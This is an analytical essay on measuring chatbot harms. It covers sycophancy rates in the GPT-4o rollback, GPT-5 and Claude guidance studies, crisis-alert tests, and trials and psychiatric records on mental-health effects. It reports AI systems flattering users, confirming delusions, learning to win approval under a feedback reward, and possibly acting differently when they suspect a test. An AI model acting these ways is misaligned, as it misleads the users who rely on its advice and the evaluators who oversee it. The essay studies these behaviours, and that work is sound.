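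OpenAI disputes the test. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished by then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Publishing when each account was linked and when each message was sent would help settle the disagreement.

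Even if OpenAI is right, the test shows a gap in protection, because a real teenager could also have a crisis in the first few hours. But new accounts are a poor guide to how alerts work for established users. If safeguards rely on weeks of history, an auditor has to maintain realistic accounts for that long, which is expensive and limits the sample. The accounts also share product settings, so a dozen failures may all come from one fault.

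The institute also can't be sure from a before-and-after comparison that the teen version caused every difference, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model or its filters around the same time. Testing teen and adult accounts side by side on the same days would help, as long as both used the same model. OpenAI could do even better by introducing a safeguard for a random half of eligible accounts first and comparing the two groups' real conversations.

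### Legal duties to report

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose safety duties specifically on consumer chatbots. Steel and colleagues argue that the law should set minimum standards for the whole product, including the choice of model, and require companies to show that they comply. Companies could still do this with test scores alone, which would leave the public without a figure for harm in live use.

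As signed in October 2025, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That would give the public a yearly figure from live conversations, but it is a count without a denominator. It could rise because more people are in crisis, because the chatbot gets better at recognising them, or because it has more users.

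A company that misses a quarter of the people who need a referral would report fewer referrals than an equally large company that misses none, and might look safer. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know how many users each company has, how many of them show signs of a crisis, and how many of those receive a referral. It would also need an independent check of conversations that each company's detector did not flag, since the people the detector missed would otherwise be left out of the count of people in crisis.

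## Harmful agreement: test scores against rates in live use

Harmful agreement, or sycophancy, is usually harder to count than crisis referrals, which are distinct events. Most agreeable replies do no damage, and many are correct. Praise for an essay is flattery only if the essay is bad. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has heard only one side, so the conversation usually lacks the facts needed to settle it.

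Suppose 100 people describe their partner's behaviour to a chatbot and ask whether the partner is manipulating them, and in 70 cases the partner is. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives 30 wrong answers, but a grader who reads the transcripts can't tell which 30. The grader can only count replies that sound more certain than a one-sided account justifies, which may be all 100. If the chatbot tells everyone that it can't judge, the grader counts none, even though 70 people miss out on support they needed.

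In a test, a developer can get around the missing facts by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checking whether the chatbot tells both people that they are in the right. If it does, at least one of those answers must be wrong. Live conversations almost never come in such pairs, so a rate from live use depends on a grader's judgement of how the chatbot answered.

### What graders count

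That judgement depends on the definition of sycophancy, and companies use different ones. After a failed update in 2025, OpenAI described sycophancy as including flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a grader that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. A reply that stokes someone's anger without praising them or giving way would count as sycophantic under OpenAI's description but might pass Anthropic's grader.

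*SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models into 2,360 prompts and had language models judge how well 16 models complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 84% on average against Anthropic's rules. This approach lets outsiders hold a company to a standard it chose. But an average over all the rules can hide a failure on one of them, and two companies' scores against their own rules aren't comparable.

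The grader's instructions can also make problems look more common than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations.

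In a pilot with three outside research groups, Anthropic had the researchers try their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. These errors are hard to catch because, for privacy reasons, nobody reads the underlying conversations in studies of live traffic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

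The best-known case of sycophancy in live use was also a failure of measurement. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company has not published how many received a sycophantic reply.

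OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the several checks the update had passed through. Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy mostly harms the user. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

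OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

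Unlike the offline evaluations, OpenAI's A/B test observed real people using the model. But it measured how much they liked the update, not whether the answers were sycophantic, so testing ten times as many users would only have given a more precise measure of user approval.

The test also wasn't independent of the training, because one change in the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of signal it had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test even if its advice had not improved. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing each one more thoroughly might not have revealed the problem either.

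Timing probably mattered too. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and a short A/B test mostly captures first reactions. Anthropic also found that ratings were poor where users seemed to have acted on a reply.

The same A/B test could have caught the change if OpenAI had graded a random sample of replies from both versions for sycophancy. Suppose the update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 8%. Grading about 1,060 replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That is a tiny fraction of the replies ChatGPT produces. It is also far fewer than the earlier examples required, because sycophancy can be fairly common and those failures were rare.

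OpenAI's testers had vague doubts, which became public only because the launch went badly. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't estimate the precision of such a warning or conclude from this case alone that OpenAI should simply have listened. But even a warning that is usually wrong can justify a closer look when the look requires grading a thousand replies and the release will reach hundreds of millions of people.

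After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers may well notice a strange new personality, but they are not a random sample of users.

### GPT-5: a large relative fall from an unknown level

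Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported measurements of sycophancy from both a test and live use. For the test, OpenAI scored replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could elicit a bad response. For live use, it compared random samples of the replies that real users received in early A/B tests. The baseline for both was the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

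| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o offline | Change from GPT-4o in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | not reported |

The two methods gave much closer results here than they did for psychosis and mania two months later, possibly because OpenAI wrote the sycophancy test to resemble ordinary traffic. But this is only one comparison, and the card gives no sample sizes or intervals for the live figures, which OpenAI calls preliminary.

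OpenAI describes the offline score as reflecting the *level* of sycophancy, so it may not be a share of replies. A score of 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic or that many replies were slightly so. A fall from 0.145 to 0.052 could likewise come from fewer sycophantic replies or from milder ones.

For live use, the card gives no absolute rate. At 2.5 billion replies a day, the same 69% reduction is compatible with very different amounts of remaining sycophancy:

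| Assumed share of GPT-4o replies that were sycophantic | Sycophantic replies a day before | After a 69% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 million | 78 million |
| 1% | 25 million | 7.8 million |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 780,000 |

In the first row, a regular user would still get a sycophantic reply at least every few weeks, while in the last row most users would go years without one. A researcher comparing ChatGPT with another chatbot, or weighing sycophancy against another fault, would need to know which row is closest to the truth.

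The missing baseline also makes the difference between free and paid users hard to interpret. If sycophancy started at 2% of replies for free users and 4% for paid users, it would now be about 0.6% and 1%, so paid users would still have the higher rate despite the larger relative improvement. A reduction per reply also doesn't show how many people benefited.

Because of detector errors, the true reduction could be larger or smaller than the measured one. If a fifth of the flags on GPT-4o's replies were false, and the number of false flags stayed the same as the model improved, a 69% fall in flags would mean an 86% fall in real cases. But OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned to score well while still agreeing in subtler ways that the grader misses. The card doesn't specify whether the live measurement used the same grader. Having people label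 a few hundred replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Even so, a fall of this size probably reflects a real improvement. Growth in use could offset it only if traffic more than tripled.

### Sycophancy when people ask Claude what to do

Anthropic has published absolute rates of sycophancy. Its guidance study began with a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then selected the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. A second classifier, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled whether Claude had been sycophantic.

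It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they supplied 0.12 × 0.25 = 3 percentage points of the total 9, or about a third of all cases. The rest can be worked out from the published figures:

| Subject | Share of guidance conversations | Share with sycophancy | Share of all sycophantic cases |
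|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | about 33% |
| All other subjects together | 88% | about 7% | about 67% |
| All guidance | 100% | 9% | 100% |

Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, 38%, but fewer cases than relationships, which implies that it made up less than 8% of guidance conversations. If its share was 2%, 10,000 guidance conversations would include 76 sycophantic ones about spirituality and 300 about relationships. Halving the rate for relationships would then prevent 150 cases, about twice as many as eliminating sycophancy about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships for this reason. The 38% rate is still more relevant to somebody deciding whether to ask Claude a spiritual question.

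Counting cases treats them all as equally serious, and they probably aren't. In conversations about relationships, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Health and wellness made up 27% of guidance, where Anthropic found questions about medication doses and infant care. The study's summary doesn't give a rate of sycophancy for health, but it must be below about 11%, because health had fewer sycophantic cases than relationships. If the rate were 5%, health would be the better target only if a sycophantic answer about health did just over twice as much harm as one about relationships.

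The harm also depends on who else a person can ask. In 22% of conversations, users mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family or professionals. Others told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Bad advice is likely to do more damage to someone with nobody to correct it, but a count of conversations weights all users equally.

Sampling error is small, at about 0.3 percentage points either way for the 9% and 1.3 for the 25%. Classifier error could be much larger. If the classifier caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, a true rate of 4.7% would appear as 9%. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations users had let it read, but the post doesn't report precision or recall. The rate of false alarms may also differ by subject. The classifier could mistake a tactful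 reply to a religious question for a failure to speak frankly, which would inflate the figure for spirituality more than the one for personal finance.

The rate also depends on the unit, which is the conversation. A conversation counts if it includes any sycophantic behaviour, so one sycophantic reply in a long and otherwise candid exchange adds as much to the rate as an hour of flattery. Keeping only one conversation per user does limit the influence of heavy users and avoids most of the clustering problem.

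The flagged conversations make up about 0.5% of all 639,000. That is about seven times the 0.076% in which Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in December 2025, but the two studies used different thresholds for severity. Confirming a delusion is far worse than agreeing too quickly that a friend behaved badly. The 0.5% excludes sycophancy in conversations that were not about personal guidance, such as inflated praise for a business plan.

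### When users push back

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, the highest rate of any subject, compared with an average of 15% for the other subjects.

These figures don't quite fit the overall rate of 9%. Weighting the pushback shares by group size implies that users pushed back in about 16% of all guidance conversations. If the sycophancy rate was 18% in those conversations and 9% in the rest, the overall rate would be 10.4%. Rounding could lower this to about 9.9%, which is still too high to be reported as 9%. Perhaps the 15% is a simple average over subjects, in which a small subject with frequent pushback counts as much as health. The post doesn't give enough detail to check this. The mismatch is too small to cast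 doubt on the link between pushback and sycophancy.

More frequent pushback explains very little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. If pushback had the same effect in every subject, the difference between 21% and 15% would add only about half a percentage point, while the gap between relationships and everything else is about 18 points. For pushback to account for the 25% rate while other conversations about relationships stayed at 9%, Claude would have to be sycophantic in 85% of the relationship conversations where the user pushed back. Something else must make these conversations difficult. The most likely cause is that Claude hears only one side of the story, which Anthropic also mentions.

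The doubling under pushback may partly come from the definition. One of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if someone challenges it. Conversations with pushback are probably longer too, which gives Claude more chances to fail.

Looking for sycophancy only in conversations where users push back would also create a selection effect, because people have little reason to object when a chatbot agrees with them from the start. Early results from the University of Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot show that Claude's refusals and disagreements tend to occur alongside user pushback. The conversations without pushback include some where Claude gave sound advice that the user accepted, but also some where it told users what they hoped to hear, which a developer would miss by checking only the arguments.

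A developer could separate the effect of pressure from these differences by taking conversations in which Claude had just given a candid answer and continuing each one twice, once with a neutral reply from the user and once with an objection that contains no new information. The difference in how often Claude then backed down from its answer would measure the effect of the objection.

### Why half the rate on a stress test is not half the rate in use

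Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it had found, such as users criticising Claude's first assessment or flooding it with one-sided detail, to write artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for the model. Anthropic then tested the new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, in four steps:

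1. Find real conversations about personal guidance that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic.
2. Give the new model part of the conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade that reply for sycophancy.

Prefilling makes the test harder because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other subjects, which suggests it learned more than how to handle the artificial relationship scenarios. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data.

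In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic wanted this behaviour, which depends on reading the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

The halved rate measures how often a model continues to be sycophantic in a conversation that already contains sycophancy, while the 25% from live use is the share of relationship conversations that contain any. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 relationship conversations contain sycophancy, and that the old model continues it in 60% of them and the new one in 30%. The number in which sycophancy continues falls from 150 to 75. If the new model starts being sycophantic as often as the old one did, 250 conversations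 still contain sycophancy and the rate in live use stays at 25%. If it starts less often, that rate falls, but the stress test doesn't measure by how much.

The choice of conversations adds to the uncertainty, because they come from people who clicked a feedback button and may differ from other users. Choosing cases where earlier models failed can also favour the new model, as in OpenAI's hard tests. Anthropic would have to run its original classifier on a fresh random sample of Opus 4.7 conversations to learn the new rate in live use. It could estimate that rate before release by replaying a random sample of guidance conversations, as OpenAI does for other failures.

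In earlier tests, Anthropic's 4.5 models did well on one measure of sycophancy and poorly on another. The first was an automated audit in which one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had the same models continue older real conversations, a method called prefilling, Opus corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 16.5% and Haiku 37%.

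Anthropic didn't limit this set to conversations with bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct, and the 10% for Opus 4.5 doesn't mean that it failed in the other 90%. The differences between the models are more informative, since all three were given the same test. Haiku 4.5 did best, which Anthropic attributes to training it to push back more, to a degree that could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

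A sycophancy score is incomplete without a measure of how often the model wrongly disagrees with users, because a chatbot that disputed everything would get a perfect score and give terrible advice. Developers could add cases where the user is plainly right to the same test and report how often the model objects, much as they already report how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Comparing companies, people and newer models

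Comparisons between companies need a shared test. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated audit that anyone can use. In November 2025 Anthropic's 4.5 models scored better on Petri's sycophancy measure than every other leading model it tested. Anthropic built the test and ran the comparison, and its models may fit its own idea of a good answer better than other models do. Other researchers can change the grading model or the scenarios and see whether the ranking holds. Like the in-house audit, Petri uses simulated users, so its scores aren't rates in live use.

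Neither OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 nor Anthropic's for guidance include a human baseline, and without one it is hard to know how bad 25% is. Friends also take sides after hearing only one side of a story. If they were too quick to agree in 40% of such conversations, people might get more candid advice from Claude, whereas replacing a friend with Claude would make things worse if the figure were 10%. The result would also depend on whether Claude was compared with friends, strangers or trained counsellors, and on whether the same grader judged the human answers without knowing who wrote them.

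Even if friends and a shared model gave harmful agreement at the same rate, the friends' mistakes would probably be less correlated, so a blunt friend may correct what a flattering one said.

Live rates are no easier to find for more recent models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model's results on user wellbeing and other standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, which is again only a relative measure.

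Test scores may also become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the case of sycophancy, a model might push back firmly against a simulated user but give way to a real one. A developer could check for this by grading random live conversations and test conversations on the same subjects with the same instructions, and comparing the rates of sycophancy for each new model.

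## From flagged conversations to harm in people's lives

A transcript records what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not whether the person then left their partner, stopped taking a medicine or hurt themselves, or whether they would have done so anyway. Even in the 0.048% of Claude conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief, researchers can see only what the user typed. To count harm, researchers have to follow people after the conversation and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

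### Excess cases

Epidemiologists define excess cases as the number of cases observed minus the number expected without the exposure. Dividing the excess by the number of people exposed gives the attributable risk.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year and 5,000 of them have a mental health crisis. Among a million similar people who don't use it, 4,000 have one. The excess is 1,000 cases, so the attributable risk is one in 1,000 users. A fifth of the users' crises are excess cases, but nobody can tell which ones, because all 5,000 users may have similar histories and transcripts.

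The result depends on how similar users and non-users are. If people turn to the chatbot because they are already struggling, its users would have had more crises than other people even without it. If 5,500 crises would be expected without the chatbot, it prevented 500 on balance, and the comparison with non-users wrongly suggested that it added to them. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not avoids this problem.

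The expected number can also be large. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that symptoms of depression or anxiety became clinically worse in about 6–8% of participants over the next two to three weeks. The rate was much the same whether people had asked for personal advice or chatted about their hobbies. Without the hobby group, a researcher might have blamed the advice for some 70,000 cases per million users. But both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many people would have got worse without one.

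### Why OpenAI's figure can't be set against a survey

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Subtracting the general population's rate from this figure is not a reliable way to estimate the excess among users.

But surveys usually ask about the past year. Suppose that 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in that time, a plausible figure for the United States. If each person's planning lasted one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, a fifth of OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. If it lasted all year, the weekly share would be 1.5%, ten times OpenAI's figure. The two sources match if planning lasts about five weeks on average. So, depending on how long planning lasts, the same survey result could mean that OpenAI's 800 million weekly users include nearly a million more people planning suicide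 than expected, about as many as expected, or far fewer.

Suicidal thoughts are more common among young adults, who are also more likely to use chatbots, so a fair comparison would also require recalculating the survey rate for a population with the same age distribution as ChatGPT's users.

Disclosure also differs, because survey interviewers ask every respondent directly, while OpenAI's detector can find only people who bring the subject up. Somebody who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may be planning suicide and never mention it. If only a fifth of those planning suicide tell ChatGPT, the true weekly share is 0.75%. But some people tell a chatbot what they would hide from an interviewer. The woman in NPR's account, for example, hid her thoughts from her family and therapist. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

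Even a reliable count well above the survey rate would not show that ChatGPT made people suicidal. Callers to a crisis line are far more likely to be suicidal than the general population, because suicidal people call it. A matching rate would not show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because ChatGPT might push some people towards suicide and help an equal number away from it.

### Trials of chatbot use

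The best-known trial is one that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, neither change can be attributed to it, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

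In a randomized trial of ChatGPT, people who used it for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more, though the result is often quoted as evidence of harm. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy, but the differences were very small. People assigned to talk by voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than those assigned to type. That is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, less than a trial of this size can usually detect, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

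In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activations to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday. The difference in emotional health between people who used the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

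The warm versions did change how people felt about the chatbot. Some participants grew sadder about parting from it while enjoying it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. It is an early warning sign, not an illness. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an attributable risk of about 4.3 percentage points, or 43,000 people per million. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants showed the pattern, so most of those participants would presumably have shown it with a cold version too.

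*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,364 participants. American adults discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a fourth group used no chatbot for the study. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with other people.

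The drop may be trivial for one person, but if everyone's satisfaction fell by the same amount, the share of people below a fixed low level would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, or 13,000 more people per million. Rose's argument about small risks to many people would then apply. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties. But they chose dilemmas in which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so ordinary use would probably have a smaller effect. Their main results also compare two chatbots, so they don't show whether people would be better off using neither.

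*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. In this trial, 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States gave up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and saw more of other people. They had mostly been using AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The paper suggests that AI may displace human contact even when people use it for work, perhaps because they no longer ask a colleague.

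Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a different result. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Both results can be right, because word games also take up time and giving up a habit isn't the reverse of starting one. The smaller trial could also have missed an effect that the larger one could detect.

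### Advice, judgement and persuasion

Bad advice does harm mainly when people act on it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of 2,302 people, 75.6% of those who asked for advice on health, careers or relationships later said they had followed it. Among those who talked about hobbies instead, 59.5% said they had followed suggestions that came up. Even when the problem was serious or the stakes were high, more than 60% said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks later, the advice group's well-being was no different from the hobby group's.

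The trial didn't measure what happens when the advice is bad, because a filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. If 75.6% of people who received such a reply acted on it, that would be about 7,300 people for every million who have one such conversation. This figure is probably too high, because *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice with poor justifications. It is still a rough estimate of how many people might act on bad advice, though not of how many would be injured.

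Some experiments deliberately give people poor advice about low-stakes problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one of them, described in detail in a preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that didn't simply take their side. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (interval 0.22 to 0.75).

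This is good evidence that flattery changes judgement, at least for a few minutes. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised, and some of them may have been right not to. The experiment also compares two chatbots, whereas a person without a chatbot might have asked a friend. Cheng and colleagues partly address this by comparing eleven leading models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, but the human answers came largely from popular Reddit comments and advice columns, both of which may be blunter than a friend would be.

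Experiments on political persuasion usually measure only changes in stated opinion, and they need fairly large groups to detect them. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group can detect a shift as small as about four points. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on whether the new opinion is better founded than the old one, which the scale doesn't measure. The UK AI Security Institute has studied what makes chatbots persuasive, including model size, personalisation and training. It reports little evidence so far that anyone is using chatbots to persuade people maliciously at scale.

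### How small an effect these studies could find

A comparison between two groups of n people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. Applying this to each study gives:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (trial it describes) | 183 | AI companion or word games | 0.41 |
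| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 | Two weeks or one day without AI | 0.22 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Text or voice | 0.22 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 0.21 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 | Sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot | 0.20 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | Personal advice or hobbies | 0.08 |
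| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Warm or cold chatbot | 0.07 |

The last two figures come from the published intervals, which adjust for how each person felt at the start. The others assume equal groups and no adjustment, and adjusting could roughly halve some of them. Stricter standards raise the smallest effect a study can detect. For example, Akbulut and colleagues, who tested personalised advice over five days, planned for 380 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations across several outcomes.

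The 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction is right at the limit of what their trial could detect. Estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too high, because a trial that happened to underestimate the same effect would not have found a significant result.

All of these figures concern averages, which rare harm barely changes. If one user in 10,000 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would shift by 0.0003 standard deviations. The most sensitive trial in the table could detect only an effect more than 200 times larger.

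### Why a trial of a thousand people misses a rare harm

Counting severe cases instead of comparing averages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chatbot causes a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000. In a trial of 1,000 people, half of whom use the chatbot, the chance that it causes even one episode is about 5%. Researchers who did see an episode couldn't tell whether it would have happened anyway. Among 1.2 billion users, the same risk would lead to psychotic episodes in 120,000 people.

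The number of participants needed depends on how common the outcome is without the chatbot:

| Share affected without the chatbot | Share affected with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 79,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| 7% | 7.01% | 102 million |

Each row assumes the same attributable risk of one in 10,000 and gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. The last row uses roughly the rate at which symptoms worsened in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. That trial could have detected a rise from 7% to about 12% in the advice groups, if participants were spread evenly over its nine conditions. Its finding of no difference in clinical worsening therefore rules out harm to one person in ten, but not harm to one in 100.

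Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Researchers cannot ethically assign someone with a history of psychosis to a chatbot that confirms delusions, so they recruit from the general population, screen for problems or remove dangerous replies. If the risk is one in 10,000 overall but falls entirely on 1% of people, it is one in 100 for them, and a trial that excludes them will miss this harm however many people it enrolls.

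### Psychiatric records

Hospital records include people whom a trial would exclude. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in one Danish region's psychiatric records, which covered nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six.

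Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this isn't a rate of harm. The records don't show how many patients used a chatbot, and clinicians didn't routinely ask. If clinicians noted one case in ten, there were 380 cases. But some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The researchers say that the notes are not evidence of cause and can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

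*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar series of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A search of records from December 2022 to April 2026 found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", most often because a chatbot had reinforced ideas they already held. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a higher share than in the other groups.

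The paper notes that most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a more sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence that the model was responsible. About 56% of the period searched falls after the release, so we would expect most cases to fall there even if the rate were steady. Chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis were more likely to record it.

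The 28 patients with delusions about AI but no known chatbot use show why it is hard to establish whether chatbots cause delusions. According to *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, people with delusions have long believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages. Some patients who now talk about ChatGPT would have talked about television in 1970. Chatbots differ in that they reply, and may agree with the delusion. To find excess cases, researchers would have to measure whether more people are becoming psychotic, not just whether more patients mention AI.

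Records could answer that question better than a trial. The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Suppose 350 of them have a first psychotic episode in an ordinary year. Chance variation between two years would hide a rise of less than about 75 cases, so the records could reveal a rise of about one case per 19,000 inhabitants. No trial so far could detect a rise that small. But researchers would then have to rule out every other change between the two years, including changes in drug use, referral habits and diagnostic practice.

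### Case reports, lawsuits and incident databases

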